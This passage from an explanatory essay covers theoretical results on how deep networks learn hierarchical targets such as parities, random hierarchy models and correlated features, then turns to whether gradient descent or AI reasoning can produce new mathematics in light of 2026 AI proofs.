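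The proof works through the levels one at a time. The first layer can learn the first-level labels directly from the input. The second level depends on the correct first-level labels, but the network has only its own outputs, which may have the right sign without being close to +1 or −1. Further layers sharpen these outputs until they are accurate enough for the next layer to use. The network needs many layers for each level, but training doesn't require information about which labels belong to which level.

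The tree of parities fits this definition, since each parity depends on only two values one level down. Daniely's theorem therefore implies that this kind of training can learn parity with advice, however long the parity is. Daniely also shows that the output of any polynomial-size circuit can be included in a learnable set of labels. Adding enough labels can therefore make any efficiently computable target learnable, including functions that look random to anyone without their secret key.

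The choice of labels is therefore crucial. Daniely models the teacher's brain as a circuit with several layers of d neurons, where each neuron depends on a few neurons in the layer before. The model doesn't assume that the teacher knows and can report every step. Each label the teacher supplies is a majority vote over k randomly chosen neurons in one layer, some of them with their signs reversed. Enough of these labels per layer will almost certainly form a learnable hierarchy. Roughly, a vote among the labels that include a given neuron reveals that neuron's value, and the next level can then be computed from these values.

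"Enough" means somewhat more than k²·d·log|X| labels per layer, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With 100 neurons per layer (d = 100), votes over three neurons (k = 3) and all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, this is about 62,000 labels per layer, ignoring constants and smaller factors. That is a lot of labels for 100 neurons. The labels must also be a random sample from every layer, but people mostly name what they are conscious of and have a use for, so whole layers of the computation may go unlabelled.

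The learning theorem also assumes that every training example has all of its labels. Daniely points out that real examples usually have only one, such as "dog" without "animal", and leaves that case to future work. The theorem therefore shows that a sufficiently rich set of labels makes a target learnable, but not that existing image collections or the internet are rich enough.

### Hidden steps that affect the final label

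A network may not need labels for the intermediate steps if the final label already contains some information about each. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved this for an artificial language. A *random hierarchy model* starts with a label and replaces it with a short string of s symbols, chosen from m possible strings. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and so on for L levels. The learner sees the final string of sᴸ symbols and has to recover the label without seeing the symbols in between.

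Suppose the hidden symbol A can become "ab" or "cd", and B can become "ac" or "bd". A certain label might be correct for 70% of inputs that begin with "ab". It must then also be correct for 70% of those that begin with "cd", because both strings come from A and the label is connected to them only through A. For "ac" and "bd", the proportion might be 40%. A layer that learns to predict the label from the first two letters therefore gives "ab" and "cd" the same output and "ac" and "bd" a different one. It has distinguished A from B, and the next layer can treat its outputs as the symbols of a shorter string.

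In a deeper hierarchy, a small part of the input is less useful for predicting the label. If the replacement rules are random, the differences in label probability shrink by a factor of about √m per level. With m = 4 and four levels, they are about 1/16, and detecting them takes about 16², or 256, examples. This agrees with the theorem, in which the number of examples grows roughly as mᴸ. Earlier experiments and heuristic arguments suggest that a shallow network needs about m to the power sᴸ examples. With s = 2 and the same m and L, that would be 4¹⁶, or about four billion, for strings of 16 symbols.

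Parity shows why the rules have to be suitably irregular. The parity of all the input bits is also a hierarchy of this kind, with two symbols and two replacements for each. The symbol +1 becomes two equal bits, and −1 becomes two different bits. But the parity of the first two bits doesn't help predict the parity of a longer string, so all pairs predict the label equally badly, and the first layer can't learn which pairs come from the same symbol. Ren and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that strings from different hidden symbols lead to measurably different label probabilities. They prove that this assumption holds with high probability for certain randomly chosen rules, when the numbers of symbols and rules grow with the length of the input.

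They also assume that each string can come from only one symbol, and that the learner knows how many symbols each replacement produces. The convolutional network has one layer for each level, groups the input in the right places and is trained one layer at a time. Human language has some hierarchical structure, but its phrases vary in length, its words are often ambiguous, and the learner does not start with a network that matches the tree.

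Ren and colleagues use the proof to identify three general conditions under which layer-by-layer learning works. The final output must correlate with the lower-level parts, training a lower layer must not make it fit higher-level structure wrongly, and the next layer must be able to use the features the lower layer learns. These conditions, especially the first, are close to Vaintrob's, but Ren and colleagues explicitly present them as sufficient, not necessary.

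### Easy features that lead to hard ones

The features of real inputs also tend to occur together, which most of the theory leaves out. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, showed that this can remove a long plateau. They trained a network to distinguish noise from inputs with hidden structure along two directions, u and v. The structured inputs have higher variance than the noise along u, which a learner can detect. Along v, they match the noise in mean and variance and differ only in more complicated statistics.

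A single neuron with d inputs needs about d·(log d)² examples to find the direction u and about d³ to find the direction v. With 100 inputs and natural logarithms, that is about 2,000 examples for u and a million for v. If the hidden variables that determine an input's position along u and v are independent, finding u doesn't help the neuron find v. But if they have any fixed positive correlation, about d·(log d)² examples are enough to find both.

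The reason is similar to that for staircase functions. With 100 inputs, a neuron's initial overlap with either direction is about 0.1. When the variables are independent, the slope towards v is proportional to the cube of the overlap with v, which is initially about 0.001. Correlation between the variables adds a term proportional to the overlap with u, which is larger and grows quickly. The neuron therefore starts turning towards v as soon as it begins to align with u. This effect requires the variables to be correlated, and making u and v point in similar directions doesn't produce it.

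In a two-layer network with 128 inputs, correlation cut the time to learn the complicated structure from over a million steps to about ten thousand and removed the plateaus. The same kind of network also learned without plateaus on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Bardone and Goldt take this resemblance as a sign that features in real images are correlated in the same way. This is plausible, but they didn't identify the hidden variables in the photographs, and learning many features at different times could also produce a smooth curve.

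Natural data could meet the assumptions of Daniely, of Ren and colleagues, or of Bardone and Goldt for some tasks and none of them for others. We can't infer from a smooth loss curve on photographs whether a dataset of mathematical problems contains the steps its hardest problems require.

### Inventing mathematical concepts

Kaarel Hänni doubts that natural tasks already contain the intermediate targets. In the group chat that Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published, Hänni said SGD probably couldn't invent most mathematical concepts "at any scale that fits in this universe", although such concepts would be useful for prediction. Hänni compared inventing a concept to solving a problem with many constraints, where a local search finds nothing but someone who thinks about the constraints can find a solution. Hänni also thought a system produced by SGD could plausibly invent concepts by thinking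 about which ones to make, but said this might require methods beyond those in common use.

Vaintrob expected trained models to get around such obstacles, for example by using language and logic to solve a parity puzzle, but expected their solutions to be more elaborate than the one a Bayesian learner would prefer. For a parity on 100 bits, the compact solution stores the secret subset in the weights and needs at most 99 two-bit operations to compute each answer. Finding the subset by Gaussian elimination takes on the order of a million operations, though a language model that did this could then write down the subset and reuse it.

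In 2026, AI solved many open problems in mathematics, which makes Hänni's reservation look too cautious. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new results, three of which it later withdrew. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a single internal model produced them after attempting about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt and an average of three hours of computing per solution. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) discusses one of the results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months during this wave of AI results.

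These proofs don't refute the claim that SGD can't directly invent such concepts, because training had set the model's weights before it received the problems. The new work went into the text it wrote while reasoning. OpenAI described an earlier set of ten solutions in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model had used roughly $2,000 worth of tokens in total, and OpenAI published the model's narrated thinking for each problem. A model that reasons this way can try a construction, work out why it fails and choose another, so it doesn't need a loss that decreases with each step towards the finished proof.

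Weight updates still had to produce a model that could reason like this. The skills this reasoning requires, such as applying a definition, checking a step or recognising that an approach has failed, are useful on many easier problems, so each can reduce the loss during training. The chain-following task is a small example of how such skills can solve harder problems, since the model solves long chains by repeating a step it learned on short ones. If mathematical reasoning works similarly, Vaintrob's claim could be right about how networks acquire their skills without limiting the theorems they can later prove.

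The evidence is also more about solving problems than inventing concepts, and a proof may only need to combine existing ideas in a new way. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's conjecture on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the model used powerful existing results from algebraic number theory, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon improved its construction. *Slopocalypse*, a critical blog post about the October release, argues that new understanding is what matters in mathematics and that solved problems are only a proxy for it.

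That objection is fair as far as counting goes, but Moshkovitz's comment is direct evidence that at least one proof contained a new idea. The results also aren't mainly lucky counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A more direct test of Hänni's claim would be to check how often mathematicians reuse definitions and constructions from AI proofs in other work.

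Vaintrob's prediction compares the algorithms inside a network with the most compact ones that would do the same job, so the length of an AI's proof doesn't test it. For example, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in number theory. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the computer-checked version has 17 million lines, and that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody knows how short a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be, so these figures don't show whether the model took an inefficient route.

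Training can also store what a model finds by reasoning in its weights. If developers train a model on its own successful solutions, the written steps become intermediate targets, as in Kim and Suzuki's experiment. In the parity example, a model could work out the secret subset by elimination, write out the chain of pair parities for many inputs and then train on those chains. Gradient descent would then learn a parity it could never have found from the final labels. This resembles Bushnaq's reply to Hänni, that a learner's current position influences which data it tries to fit next. Each weight update would still be a local step, but the intermediate targets would come from the model's own reasoning.
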